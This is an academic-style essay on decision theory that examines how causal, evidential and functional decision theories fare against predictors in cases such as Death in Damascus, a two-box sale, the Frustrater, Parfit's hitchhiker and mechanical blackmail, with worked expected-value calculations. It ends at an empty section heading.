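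Neal sets some conditions for such a case to be a genuine Newcomb problem. Participants must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thoughts might influence the prediction. They must also be free to change their minds. Finally, nothing they know about themselves, including which choice they are leaning towards, may give them reason to think the predictor is more or less accurate than its record suggests. This last condition blocks the tickle defence, which relies on self-knowledge to make the act uninformative about the prediction.

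Neal argues that the rational choice in such cases is to take both boxes. He relies partly on intuition, hoping that everyone will agree once they see how the predictor works, and a committed one-boxer could point out that one-boxers still average $199,000 more at 60 per cent accuracy. But a predictor who works from ages and grades looks much more like Wells's observer of eye colour than like a mind-reader. Such a predictor doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so the comparison with a calculator doesn't apply either. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for one-boxing assumes a predictor who reasons about how the agent reasons, so it gives little support to one-boxing when the predictor uses only statistics.

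Neal argues that a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology and may be beyond any. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where a mind is whatever plays the right functional role, the simulation would itself be a conscious person who could not tell that she was simulated. A participant facing the boxes would then have to allow that she might be the simulation. If she is, her choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks this is as likely as not, and she wants the real participant to have the money. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 with probability one half and forgoes $1,000 with probability one half, so CDT recommends taking one box.

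Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer to every concrete version of the problem. It recommends two boxes against a fallible predictor who uses statistics and one box against a simulator. The one-box recommendation depends on functionalism and on the claim that only a simulation could be so accurate, and many philosophers would dispute one or the other. Predictors in blackmail and deterrence, such as a kidnapper or a rival general, fall between these two types. They consider what the agent would have reason to do when her turn came, which is more than consulting statistics but less than simulating her thoughts in detail.

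## Opponents who bet on the agent's next choice

Kidnappers, rival generals and anyone who plays the agent at rock-paper-scissors for money have a stake in what she does. Newcomb's predictor gains nothing from being right, and an agent who takes both boxes never loses money. When an opponent profits by matching or avoiding her choice, she often has no dominant option. Under CDT, she then has to weigh her options by her confidence in each state, and that confidence depends partly on what she expects herself to do.

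### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says they have an appointment tomorrow. Death has already chosen the city by predicting where the man will be, and can't change it now. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He will die if he and Death are in the same city tomorrow, and live otherwise.

Levinstein and Soares give a version with dollar amounts in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). The man values his life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death's predictions are never wrong.

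| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flees | 999 | −1 |

According to CDT, staying is worth 1,000(1 − x) and fleeing is worth 1,000x − 1, where x is his confidence that Death will be in Damascus. If he is 90 per cent confident that he will stay, he is also 90 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus, since Death always predicts correctly. Staying is then worth 100 and fleeing 899, so CDT favours fleeing. But leaning towards fleeing is evidence that he will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. Once he is 90 per cent confident that he will flee, staying is worth 900 and fleeing 99, so CDT favours staying. Each tentative decision makes the other option look better, which philosophers call *decision instability*.

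The two options are equally good when 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000x − 1, which gives x = 0.5005. He is then 50.05 per cent confident that he will stay, and each option is worth 499.50 under CDT, although he knows that he will get either 0 or −1. An agent who follows EDT expects to die whichever city she chooses, so she stays and saves the dollar.

### A coin that Death cannot foresee

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed gave the man a third option. In Levinstein and Soares's retelling, fleeing is now free, and the man can buy a truly random coin for $1 and let the toss decide where he goes. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. He is certain to die without the coin but has an even chance of living with it. That chance is worth $500 to him, so the coin seems well worth buying.

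Under CDT, he should not buy the coin. The values of staying and fleeing add up to 1,000 whatever x is, so at least one of them is 500 or more. Tossing the coin is worth their average minus the price, or 499. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so under CDT he should refuse the coin at any price above zero. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's original version, which puts the value of life at 10 and leaves the price as an arbitrary small amount.

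### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use similar arithmetic to design a sale in which the seller profits from buyers who follow CDT. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. If she expected him to buy one box, she filled only the other, and if she expected him to buy neither, she filled both. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. He cannot choose at random in a way that she can't foresee.

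Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An agent who follows EDT therefore does not buy a box.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be a CDT agent's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box, the second box or neither, so that p₁ + p₂ + p₀ = 1. Each box is full unless she expected him to buy it, so his probability that the first is full is p₀ + p₂, and his probability that the second is full is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it for $1. Declining would gain him nothing, so he buys. Once he has paid, his purchase becomes evidence about the prediction, and he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75.

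The seller's predictions can be much less accurate than this. If they were right 55 per cent of the time, she could use $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would value at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would contain $0.945 on average. In general, if her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will make her a profit.

Lewis defended two-boxers in Newcomb's problem by saying that they never had a chance at the million. The buyer can't use this defense, because he could have kept his money by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that anyone who can predict a CDT agent has a reason to offer him these boxes, whereas nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's problem in real life.

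Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, discusses a similar case that he devised with Wells, called the Frustrater. The agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, that together contain $100. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in B if it expected her to take A, in A if it expected her to take B, and $50 in each if it expected her to take the envelope. Because the boxes together contain $100, at least one of them always has an expected value of $50 or more, so under CDT she should take a box rather than the envelope. Since the predictor is reliable, the box she takes is almost always empty.

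Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) has the same instability without an opponent. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) assigns 100 to a successful press, −1,000 to Paul's own death and 0 to not pressing. If Paul starts out 95 per cent confident that he is not a psychopath, the expected value of pressing is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so CDT tells him to press. But if he pressed, he would think it 90 per cent likely that he was about to die.

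### Paying to avoid one's own next choice

The buyer of the boxes loses only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

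He knows that if the boxes are on offer he will buy one. On Monday he can predict this purchase like any other future event, and he expects it to lose him $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 is better, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A set of deals that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them is called a *Dutch book*. Some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility, the principle that CDT refines, rely on the claim that rational agents do not accept one.

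The Monday offer also shows that the buyer is inconsistent, since he thinks on Monday that buying a box is a bad bet and on Tuesday that it is a good one. CDT changes its advice in Newcomb's problem too, but only once the predictor has acted and the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. Here the seller has made her prediction by Monday, so the only relevant change by Tuesday is that the purchase has become the buyer's present choice. Tuesday's choice seems to be the mistake, because anyone who expected to buy a box on Tuesday would sensibly pay $0.20 to prevent it, whatever theory they followed on Monday.

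Spencer reaches a similar result with a choice between two rooms. The agent gets $35 in the first and faces the Frustrater in the second. If she follows CDT, she expects that in the second room she would choose a box that is almost certainly empty, so she enters the first, although she could have taken the $40 in the second. Spencer argues that this violates a principle that causal theorists should accept: a rational agent prefers a decision in which she knows that some option would yield a given sum to one in which every option yields less. An agent might have reason to avoid the better decision if she expected to choose badly, but perfectly rational agents don't expect that.

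Spencer, however, does not think that sure losses are always irrational. He describes a Newcomb-like problem with a bet attached, in which an agent who follows CDT is likely to make a pair of choices that guarantees a $15 loss, although another pair would have guaranteed her $25. He finds nothing wrong with either of her choices, and compares her earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, the Dutch book alone does not refute CDT. The single sale is the more serious problem because it involves only one choice, so it can't be explained as a conflict between earlier and later selves.

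### Deliberating to equilibrium

These calculations apply the formula once, to whatever probabilities the agent happens to have. Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012), building on work by Skyrms (1990), think that an agent should not act until she has taken into account what her own leanings tell her. Solomon describes the process in four steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of each option using current probabilities.
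2. Become somewhat more confident of choosing the option that is currently best.
3. Revise the probabilities of the states in the light of that change.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

In Death in Damascus the process ends at the 50.05 per cent found above. Causal theorists disagree about what the man should do then. Joyce thinks he may go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks that at that point CDT tells him only what to believe. William Harper held that he should carry out the mixture itself, so that his reasoning in effect turns him into a chance device. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that the mixed decisions proposed by Arntzenius and David Wallace often depend on a mistaken way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

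Schwarz thinks the one-step calculation is a straw man. It would let an agent choose an act while knowing that another was sure to be better, and he knows of nobody who has defended that. In the button case, he says, CDT tells Paul to become undecided. On Solomon's figures, deliberation ends with Paul about 95 per cent confident that he will not press. This is close to what most people think he should do, although Joyce's view would still permit him to press.

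Deliberation does not help the buyer of the boxes. At every stage, he expects to gain at least $0.50 from at least one box and nothing from declining, so he becomes steadily more confident that he will buy. He ends up certain that he will take a box but undecided about which one. If the seller can still predict his choice three times out of four, he loses the same $0.25. For the same reason, deliberation never leads a risk-neutral agent to the Frustrater's envelope.

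Some causal theorists require the final choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that CDT still ranks it best on the supposition that the agent will choose it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but no option in the sale is. A buyer who knew he would take the first box would prefer the second, and vice versa. If he knew he would decline, he would expect both boxes to be full and would prefer to buy one. So if he can't randomise, the requirement rules out the losing purchase and every alternative to it.

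### Whether the opponent can predict the tie-break

An undecided agent still has to act, and it matters whether the opponent can foresee how the tie will break. Schwarz works through the possibilities for Ahmed's case in the blog post *Dicing with death*. Survival is worth 10, death 0, and the coin costs a small fee d. The table gives the average payoffs for a CDT agent who remains undecided.

| What Death can predict | Follows CDT | Follows EDT |
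|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

An agent who follows CDT does worse only in the third row, the case Ahmed has in mind. In the first two rows she does better, because her indecision gives her for free what she would pay for if she followed EDT, or what the coin can't provide.

The sale works the same way. If the buyer breaks the tie in a way the seller can't foresee, and she fills one box, he finds the $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. An EDT agent declines and gains nothing. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, points this out and adds that such a buyer has no reason to pay on Monday either.

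This reply stops the loss, but only for agents whom nobody can predict. Lu argues that Death could not predict the tie-break, since simulating the man's deliberation would show Death only that he ends up undecided. That is true of the deliberation, but something in the man's brain then breaks the tie, and an opponent who knows enough about him may be able to predict that too. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has read its code. People are harder to predict, but the seller needs only a small edge. By October 2020 one online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

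Even a truly random coin isn't enough to protect the buyer. Under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than taking the better box, so a buyer can follow CDT and still be predictable, for example by always breaking ties alphabetically. If a buyer does toss coins, the seller can empty both boxes whenever she sees him do it. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so CDT rules it out, and the buyer is again choosing in a way the seller can predict.

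Schwarz accepts that an opponent who can foresee the tie-break is a problem for CDT. Being undecided between Aleppo and Damascus then means certain death, so every definite choice looks better. But each definite choice looks worse than some other once the agent settles on it, so no choice or state of indecision is stable. He suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or that it needs a further rule for choosing among unstable states, and he notes that one natural measure favours the coin. For the sale, he finds it intuitively better to buy neither box. A further rule with that result would save the buyer's money, but it would be an addition to CDT, and Schwarz has only sketched it.

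### Accepting the verdict

Other causal theorists say the man is right to refuse the coin. Joyce says buying it would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have", because a man who thinks Death equally likely to be in either city already gives himself an even chance of survival. Solomon adds that if Death has gone to Damascus, the man would be safe going to Aleppo, and tossing the coin would halve his chance of survival. The coin is as likely to increase his danger as to reduce it.

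Lu compares two goalkeepers, each of whom saves 99 per cent of penalties. One watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment. The other chooses a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. Lu thinks the kicker should use it against the first goalkeeper, whom it would confuse, but not against the second, who has already chosen a side. On Lu's account, people want to buy the coin because they mistake Death for the first goalkeeper.

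The comparison explains the intuition but doesn't help the kicker score more often. If the second goalkeeper predicts 99 per cent of ordinary shots correctly but can't predict what the gadget will do, kickers who use the gadget score half the time and the others score once in a hundred. Lu grants that causal theorists would do badly in a genuine case of this kind, but blames the situation rather than the theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, Williamson similarly argues that Egan's button is not a counterexample, given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem.

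Ahmed answers Joyce with a new case in *Frustration and Delay*. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. A brain scan has predicted, with at least 99 per cent accuracy, which box the contestant will eventually take, and the money is in the other one. She may take either box now, or accept a free $1,000 first and then choose. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't change what is in the boxes or which one she will take.

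Under CDT, she should turn down the $1,000. The values of the two boxes add up to $1,000,000, so taking the better one now is worth at least $500,000 to her. If she accepts the $1,000, her choice of box becomes a future event, and she is 99 per cent confident that she will pick the empty one, so this option is worth only about $11,000 to her. Yet contestants who accept the $1,000 average about $11,000, while those who refuse average about $10,000. Joyce's reply that the contestant already has as good a gamble as the coin would give her does not help here, because she can take the $1,000 and still have that gamble.

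### Changing how the theory treats uncertainty

Solomon thinks the Frustrater's envelope appeals to people because it is safe. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice, in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares probabilities, a 50 per cent chance of a gain adds only a quarter of the gain's value. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25 per cent chance for each box. Each box is worth $31.25 to her, so she takes the $40 envelope. If she instead deliberates to equilibrium, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, she ends up about 85 per cent likely to take the envelope.

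Solomon argues that she will then also choose correctly between Spencer's two rooms, since she expects to get $40 in the second. The argument works if she is sure to take the envelope. But at the equilibrium just described she has about a 13 per cent chance of leaving with nothing, and squaring probabilities makes the second room worth about $30 to her, so she still prefers the $35.

Risk aversion is also a weak defence against the seller. A buyer who squares probabilities and thinks a given box equally likely to be full or empty values buying it at −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −$0.25, so he declines. But the seller can put $3.50 in each box she fills instead of $3. Suppose that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have expected either of the other two choices. She will then sometimes fill both boxes because she wrongly expects him to buy neither, so he must always think some box has at least a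 0.5625 probability of being full. Buying that box is worth at least −1 + 3.5 × 0.5625², or about $0.11, to him. He buys it and loses $0.125 on average. Solomon himself says that risk aversion makes no difference to the coin, since all three of the man's options are equally risky.

Gallow's version of CDT compares, roughly, how much the agent would expect to regret each choice. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* shows that it recommends the Frustrater's envelope. With a perfect predictor, someone who took a box would expect to be $40 worse off than with the envelope, while someone who took the envelope would expect to be only $10 worse off than with a box. But if the boxes together contain $200, that $10 rises to $60, and the theory recommends a box that is certain to be empty. An agent who follows the theory also loses money to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. A buyer expects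 to regret buying by $0.25, whereas someone who declined would think each box at least 75 per cent likely to be full and expect to regret not buying it by $1.25 or more.

A more effective change is to let the agent have several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution on which it does worst. On one distribution the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is. Neither box is then worth $1, so the buyer declines on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest this repair, and Borchert has applied imprecise probabilities to the Frustrater. One objection is that some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept at least one of two bets if one wins whenever the other loses. The seller's boxes fit this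 description, since whenever one is empty the other is full, but the sale itself is a reason to doubt the principle.

This repair keeps the dominance principle, and Levinstein and Soares describe a case that no theory with that principle can get right by their standards. The man can now also pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. After the cost of the climb, he gets 500 if he meets Death there and −1 if he does not. In either city he gets 0 if he meets Death and 1,000 if he does not. Both cities are better than the mountain wherever Death has gone, so causal theorists must choose a city. They meet Death there and get 0, while an agent who climbs meets Death on the mountain and gets 500. A causal theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that the climber gave up 500, because Death was on the mountain and she would have survived and got 1,000 in either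 city.

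## Blackmail: why the agent who would pay is threatened

A blackmailer wants a target whose choice is obvious in advance, whereas Death and the seller of boxes do well against an agent who can't settle on a choice. An agent who follows CDT suits the blackmailer because, once the threat has arrived, paying is plainly better for the agent than refusing.

### The mechanical blackmail case

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. If she starts the program, it sends the agent a letter, and then only a payment of $1,000 from him within 24 hours can stop it. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she is quite sure that he will pay. She predicts his actions perfectly.

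The program makes the threat believable because, once the victim refuses, the blackmailer can't back out to save herself $1,000,000. The game therefore fits the threat tree, with g and p equal to $1,000 and h and c equal to $1,000,000. Schwarz's example in *On Functional Decision Theory* has the same structure but no program. Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion and is thinking of demanding hush money. If she does, Donald can refuse by exposing her as a blackmailer, but that would also reveal his indiscretion, so both would suffer.

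Backward induction starts with the agent's move, when the program is already running and he has the letter. Under every dependency hypothesis he still takes seriously, he loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so if he follows CDT he pays. The blackmailer, who moves first, predicts this. She gains $1,000 if she starts the program and nothing if she doesn't, so she starts it. If she had expected him to refuse, she would have expected to lose $1,000,000 herself and would not have started it.

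An agent who follows EDT also pays. He already knows the blackmailer's decision, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the opaque box contains. Since he knows from the letter that the program is running, nothing he does now can be evidence that it isn't. Given the letter, news that he has paid is $999,000 better than news that he has refused.

The blackmailer doesn't need to be a perfect predictor, but she does need to be a good one. Let r be the probability that the agent will pay. Starting the program is worth

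1,000r − 1,000,000(1 − r)

to her on average, which is positive only if r is greater than 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9 per cent. For the general threat tree, the condition is r > h/(g + h). With so much to lose and so little to gain, she needs odds of a thousand to one.

A target could therefore protect himself without being certain to refuse. If he would refuse one time in 500, and she knew it, the program would bring her $998 in payments and cost her $2,000 in damage on average, so she would leave it off. But an agent who follows CDT can't offer even this small chance of refusal. When the letter comes, refusing one time in 500 would cost him $1,998 more on average than always paying, and he can no longer gain anything by it.

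### When refusing is the better policy

The comparison so far has been between two acts after the letter arrives, but one can also compare two policies before the blackmailer makes a prediction. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. An agent with a policy of paying always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, and then loses $1,000,000, so his average loss is $1,000,000e. Refusing is the better policy if e is below 0.1 per cent.

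| Error rate | Average loss, would pay | Average loss, would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that at an error rate of 0.09 per cent, an agent who follows FDT refuses to pay, even after he has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that he would pay if the error rate were 0.011 per cent. By their own method, his expected loss from refusing at that rate would be only $110, so they apparently meant 0.11 per cent.

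Real blackmailers don't find every potential payer. If a payer receives the threat with probability t and a refuser with probability e, their average losses are tp and ec, so refusing is the better policy when

e/t < p/c.

With the stakes above, refusing is the better policy only if it makes the threat more than a thousand times less likely. If payers have only a 10 per cent chance of receiving the letter, they lose $100 on average, and an error rate of 0.09 per cent is then far too high for refusing to be worthwhile. If the blackmailer is equally accurate about both kinds of people, she has to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for refusing to be better.

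Refusal looks much better when the demand is large relative to the damage. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the target is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher with access to its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. If the damage is exactly $150 million, the critical ratio is two thirds. Refusing would be the better policy even if the researcher mistook refusers for payers three times in five, since it would lose $90 million on average, while paying would lose $100 million.

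Blackmail also stops being profitable if the blackmailer is wrong too often. If she demands $1,000, as before, and half the people she considers would pay, she collects $1,000,000 for every thousand payers and loses $1,000,000,000e for every thousand refusers. She breaks even at an error rate e of 0.1 per cent, which is also the rate at which refusing stops being the better policy. If she errs more often, her targets would do better to be payers, but she is losing money and has a reason to stop. At these stakes, an error rate that favours paying is profitable for her only if more than half of her potential targets would pay.

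If he could, an agent who follows CDT would bind himself to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction, just as the hitchhiker would hand over the watch. Doing so is worth up to $1,000 to an agent who would otherwise certainly be a target. For the same reason, a designer who follows CDT and expects her machine to meet blackmailers will build it to refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out this mismatch between the agents CDT recommends building and the choices it recommends making.

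The binding has to come early enough, though. In a further version of the stock-market case, the researcher has copied the agent's *original* source code. The agent can still modify itself so that it will refuse to pay, and the researcher must predict from the old code whether it will do so. Under CDT, the agent should not modify itself, because doing so now has no influence on what the old code would do. The change would give no protection against the virus and would force the agent to refuse once the virus was out. An agent that is certain the researcher will predict payment would spend $49 million to avoid the modification, because being unable to pay would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A person would be in a similar position if a blackmailer judged him by how he behaved ten years ago.

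### Visible boxes and the hitchhiker

The target of blackmail has already seen the result of the prediction when choosing, unlike the agent in the standard Newcomb problem. To isolate this difference, Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the first box. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

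Under CDT he should take both boxes, just as when the second box is opaque. EDT now agrees, because he can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 would give him no further evidence that it is there. EDT therefore doesn't capture a common motive for taking one box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes were reasoning as EDT requires. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasons applied just as well when both boxes were transparent.

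If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when he sees that the second box is full averages $990,010. The last $10 comes from the rare times he finds that box empty and takes the $1,000. An agent who always takes both averages $11,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the contents does him so much harm.

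Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem once he reaches the city. He has already had the lift, just as the agent with the boxes has already seen the million, so under both CDT and EDT he should keep his $1,000. But the driver predicts whether hitchhikers will pay and is right 99 per cent of the time, so those who would not pay are nearly always left in the desert. A hitchhiker who would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who would not pay loses $990,000.

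Blackmail has the same structure, but with the amounts at stake reversed. In each case, the table assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Hitchhiker | Visible boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent has seen | The letter | The city | A full second box |
| The act that costs him more | Refusing | Paying the driver | Leaving the $1,000 |
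| Its extra cost at that point | $999,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| How often he must do it, at 99% accuracy | 1% of the time | 99% of the time | 99% of the time |
| Accuracy above which the policy does better | 99.9% | 50.03% | 50.03% |

The hitchhiker who would pay gives up a small sum almost every time and almost always gets something far larger in return. The agent who would refuse blackmail almost never has to do so, but when he does, refusing costs him nearly a million dollars, while his policy protects him only from losing a thousand. Against predictors who are right 99 per cent of the time, the best policies are to pay the driver, leave the $1,000 in its box *and* pay the blackmailer. Someone who judges choices by policies can therefore think it rational to pay the driver without being committed to defying every blackmailer.

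Yudkowsky and Soares notice that many people would pay the driver but take both visible boxes, although the two problems are equivalent. They suggest that people picture the desert in one case and the money in the other, and that failing to pay the driver also feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. However, the moral feeling may reflect something the hitchhiker values. If he cares about keeping his word, paying the $1,000 lets him keep it, and CDT can count that as an effect of paying. Schwarz suspects that much of the case for FDT depends on assuming that agents care only about things like money, pleasure and years in prison.

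Schwarz also accepts that an ideally rational agent who knew about the boxes in advance would bind himself to leave the $1,000, if he could. But on his view, when the time comes, such an agent carries out an earlier plan, like an automaton, rather than deciding to leave the money. It also doesn't follow that everyone should bind themselves in case they meet Newcomb's predictor, because they might meet another demon instead. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

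A reader of Schwarz's blog answered that such demons are rare, whereas people constantly judge one another's character and offer or withhold trust accordingly. That seems right, and it shows that the policy comparison depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. Likewise, the thresholds for blackmail depend on what sort of people write threatening letters.

### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

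Schwarz replies to the mechanical blackmail case with one in which the demand is much smaller. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because a person who would refuse probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. Schwarz cannot see how that is relevant to someone who has been, since for them "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

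He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a refuser can really find himself in this situation. He also adds that you are certain never to face a similar one again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Without that certainty, CDT might itself favour refusal as an investment in reputation. At the stakes of the mechanical case, to be worth its cost, refusing would have to prevent at least 999 later demands for $1,000.

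The first clarification responds to *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, which dismisses the case by arguing that FDT agents never end up in it. That is true only if the blackmailer cannot be wrong. But then the letter would prove that its recipient was going to pay, and it would be hard to say in what sense he was still choosing.

William MacAskill generalizes the complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle says that an agent who is certain what each of his options would bring about should choose the one with the best result. Schwarz's victim is certain that he will lose a dollar if he pays and be ruined if he doesn't, so the principle implies that he should pay.

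The reply is that the victim is considering only one of the places where his decision has effects. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn considers a version in which a refuser has a one in a googol (10^100) chance of being the target, and values ruin at $1,000,000. An agent who would pay is then almost sure to lose $1, while an agent who would refuse has a negligible average loss. The blackmailer predicts the victim's choice by running his decision procedure, so, Heighn argues, his decision is made first in her head and only later in his. If he refuses in her head, she will almost certainly never write to him.

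Schwarz would say that the victim is the person with the letter, who can't now affect what goes on in the blackmailer's head. But suppose the prediction consists of a conscious simulation, as in Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem. The person reading the letter might then be the simulation, in which case refusing would cause the blackmailer to leave the real victim alone. An even chance of being the simulation was enough to favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it is not enough to favour refusing here. In the mechanical case, if the reader expects the real victim to pay, refusing would save him $1,000 if she is the simulation, but cost her an extra $999,000 if she is the real victim. To favour refusing, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent confident that she was the simulation.

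Heighn's googol makes it easy to miss how accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to be the better policy. When the demand is $1 and ruin counts as $1,000,000, the threshold error rate p/c is one in a million. If the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers once in 100,000 times, which would be astonishing accuracy for anyone judging people, a policy of refusing loses $10 on average and a policy of paying loses $1. An agent who follows FDT would then pay, as Schwarz thinks he should. A reader pointed out in 2022 that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that this depended on how fallible the blackmailer was, but replied that he needed only one possible case in which she was reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

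Such a case is possible, but it is hard to see how anyone could know they were in it. The relevant error rate covers every way a letter might reach a refuser. The blackmailer might misjudge him, confuse him with somebody else, or not be making predictions at all. If even one blackmailer in 100,000 writes to everyone, a refuser's chance of getting a letter is already ten times too high. And if a refuser does get a letter demanding $1, it is much more likely to come from a blackmailer who writes to everyone than from a brilliant predictor who made a one-in-a-million mistake.

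The small demand makes paying seem obvious, but it also makes refusal a bad policy against almost any real blackmailer. The two views disagree more often when the demand is large. If she asked for $100,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, refusing would be the better policy at any error rate below 10 per cent, which a shrewd judge of character might achieve. Schwarz's argument still applies, since the victim with the letter would save $900,000 by paying, but it is less obvious here that anyone who refused would be insane.

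The remaining dispute is about how to measure success. Schwarz distinguishes two methods. The first compares people who face the same choice, and among them those who pay do much better. Those who refuse may do better under the second, which also counts how often each kind of person comes to face that choice. Schwarz prefers the first method because he thinks a decision theory should give good results across many decision problems, however they arose, but he admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. In the discussion under *A Reaction*, a commenter quotes Caspar Oesterheld's remark that decision theorists have no agreed measure of success and that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a theory.

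*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* reaches a similar position from the other side. It describes a ransomware gang that can lock a company's files and demand $100. If the company refuses, the gang has wasted its work and attracted police attention and bad publicity, so it first predicts whether the company would pay. A company that refuses on principle will, very rarely, lose its files to a gang that predicted wrongly. The essay treats this loss as a normal part of a good strategy, since players of games often accept a loss in one branch for gains in the others. It concludes that critics are judging the branch in which the company loses its files, while defenders are judging the whole policy, and that the word "rational" probably cannot decide between them.

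Schwarz suggests that agents could also avoid blackmail by having different preferences. If Donald is proud enough to prefer bringing Stormy down with him to paying her, then refusing is his best act under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to approach him. *A Reaction* objects that this replaces the problem with another one, as if the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. The objection is fair if the question is how someone with Donald's original preferences should choose. But Schwarz is answering the claim that an agent needs FDT to succeed, and a proud follower of CDT also succeeds. His pride has to be strong, worth more than $999,000 to him in the mechanical case. It is also less flexible than a policy, because he would refuse even when the blackmailer was a poor predictor and paying would have been wiser.

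### The termite letter

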